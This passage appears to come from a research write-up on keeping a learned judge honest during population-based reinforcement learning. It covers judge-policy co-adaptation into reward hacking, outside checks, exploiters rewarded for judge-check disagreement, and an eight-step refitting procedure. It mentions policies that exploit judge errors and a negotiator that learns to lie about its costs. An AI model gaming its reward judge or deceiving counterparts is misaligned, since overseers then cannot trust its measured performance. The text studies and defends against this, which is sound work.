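The main objection to updating the judge is that the judge and policy may settle together on a new form of reward hacking. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe this as common, with the two adapting to each other and stabilising shared blind spots instead of removing them. The risk is greatest when the new labels come from the judge or from the policy's own progress. Human labels reduce the risk but don't remove it, because people can also be impressed by a negotiator's confident account of how well it did.

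One reply is to compare the judge with an outside check that is not used to train the judge or the policy. For tasks with a definite answer, the check could be an answer key, or a judge that commits to its own answer first. In the haggling example, the developers know both private limits, so they can calculate how the surplus was divided, even if the reward model also scores politeness. For open-ended tasks, experts with more time and information than the ordinary labellers could examine a few transcripts.

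Developers also have to keep the check out of policy selection. If they choose among many checkpoints by their results on it, they will favour those it happens to overrate. The check needs enough transcripts as well. With 400, a pass rate has a standard error of up to 2.5 percentage points, so developers could notice the inflation that Zhou measured but not a gap of 2 points. The check reveals only the errors it was designed to measure, so a check on prices would not show that a negotiator had learned to lie about its costs.

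### Exploiters aimed at the judge

In AlphaStar's league, exploiters found weaknesses in other agents. An exploiter rewarded by the judge cannot find the judge's weaknesses in the same way, because that reward does not distinguish good play from the judge's error.

An exploiter can look for errors if its reward is the difference between the judge's score and the check's score on the same scale:

$$\hat R(\tau) - V(\tau),$$

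where $\hat R(\tau)$ is the judge's score for transcript $\tau$ and $V(\tau)$ is the check's. The table shows the average rewards against the even mixture of rock, paper and scissors, assuming that the check is correct.

| Exploiter's play | Judge's payoff | Check's payoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper or scissors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0.2 | −1 | 1.2 |

Both kinds of exploiter would choose F here, but only the one rewarded for disagreement shows that F's success is an error. If the population had a real weakness worth 0.5, the exploiter rewarded for the judge's score, unlike the other, would use that weakness and might never discover F.

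A judge can also do harm by underrating good behavior that departs from the current mixture. To find these cases, a second exploiter could receive the difference as its reward, with the sign reversed.

Disagreement may come from errors in the check, and training an exploiter on the check will push it toward those errors too. Developers would therefore need to inspect the largest disagreements before using them as labels, and keep a separate check to measure the final result. Training an exploiter also requires scoring many transcripts, which is practical with a price formula but not with experts. When the check relies on experts, developers could have them score a sample of the population's existing transcripts, although this would find only errors that the population already exploits.

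### A combined procedure

The following procedure combines these methods and is not taken from any one of them. The numbers are for a population of twelve, with three in the current mixture, and a budget of 1,000 new comparisons per round.

1. Freeze the judge and the existing population, train new members against the current mixture, and store all the transcripts.
2. Choose transcripts to label. The three members of the mixture form 6 pairings with themselves and each other, and another 27 pairings consist of one of them and a member outside the mixture. These 27 are the lone departures that unilateral coverage requires. The remaining 45 pairings involve only older opponents.
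3. Spend 300 comparisons on the 6 pairings, 540 on the 27 and 160 on the 45. Where possible, compare a departure with play from the mixture in the same scenario, so that the label shows what the departure changed.
4. Train a disagreement exploiter if the check is cheap enough, and add its confirmed discoveries to the labels.
5. Refit the judge from its original starting model on the old and new labels together, after correcting or removing old labels that no longer hold.
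6. Rescore the stored transcripts and solve the payoff table again.
7. Compare the new judge with the separate check on fresh transcripts. If the judge still overrates the new mixture, collect more labels before continuing.
8. Resume training with new members that start from the original policy.

Step 3 assigns 50 labels to each pairing within the mixture, 20 to each departure and three or four to each pairing of older opponents. The labels from older opponents help preserve earlier corrections to the judge. Keeping F in the payoff table serves a similar purpose, because if F returns to the mixture after a later refit, the refit has probably undone the correction that made F lose.

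Wolf and colleagues tested repeated refitting, pooled labels and restarts from the original policy, using a simulated labeller and no co-players. Zhang and colleagues tested labels from play in which only one player deviated, using small games and a fixed dataset. Zhou's hidden answer key and the gold models show that an outside check can reveal inflation while the training reward is still rising. The arguments for rescoring the table and for using the disagreement exploiter are based on the calculations above, not on those experiments. The division of labels in step 3 is only an illustration.
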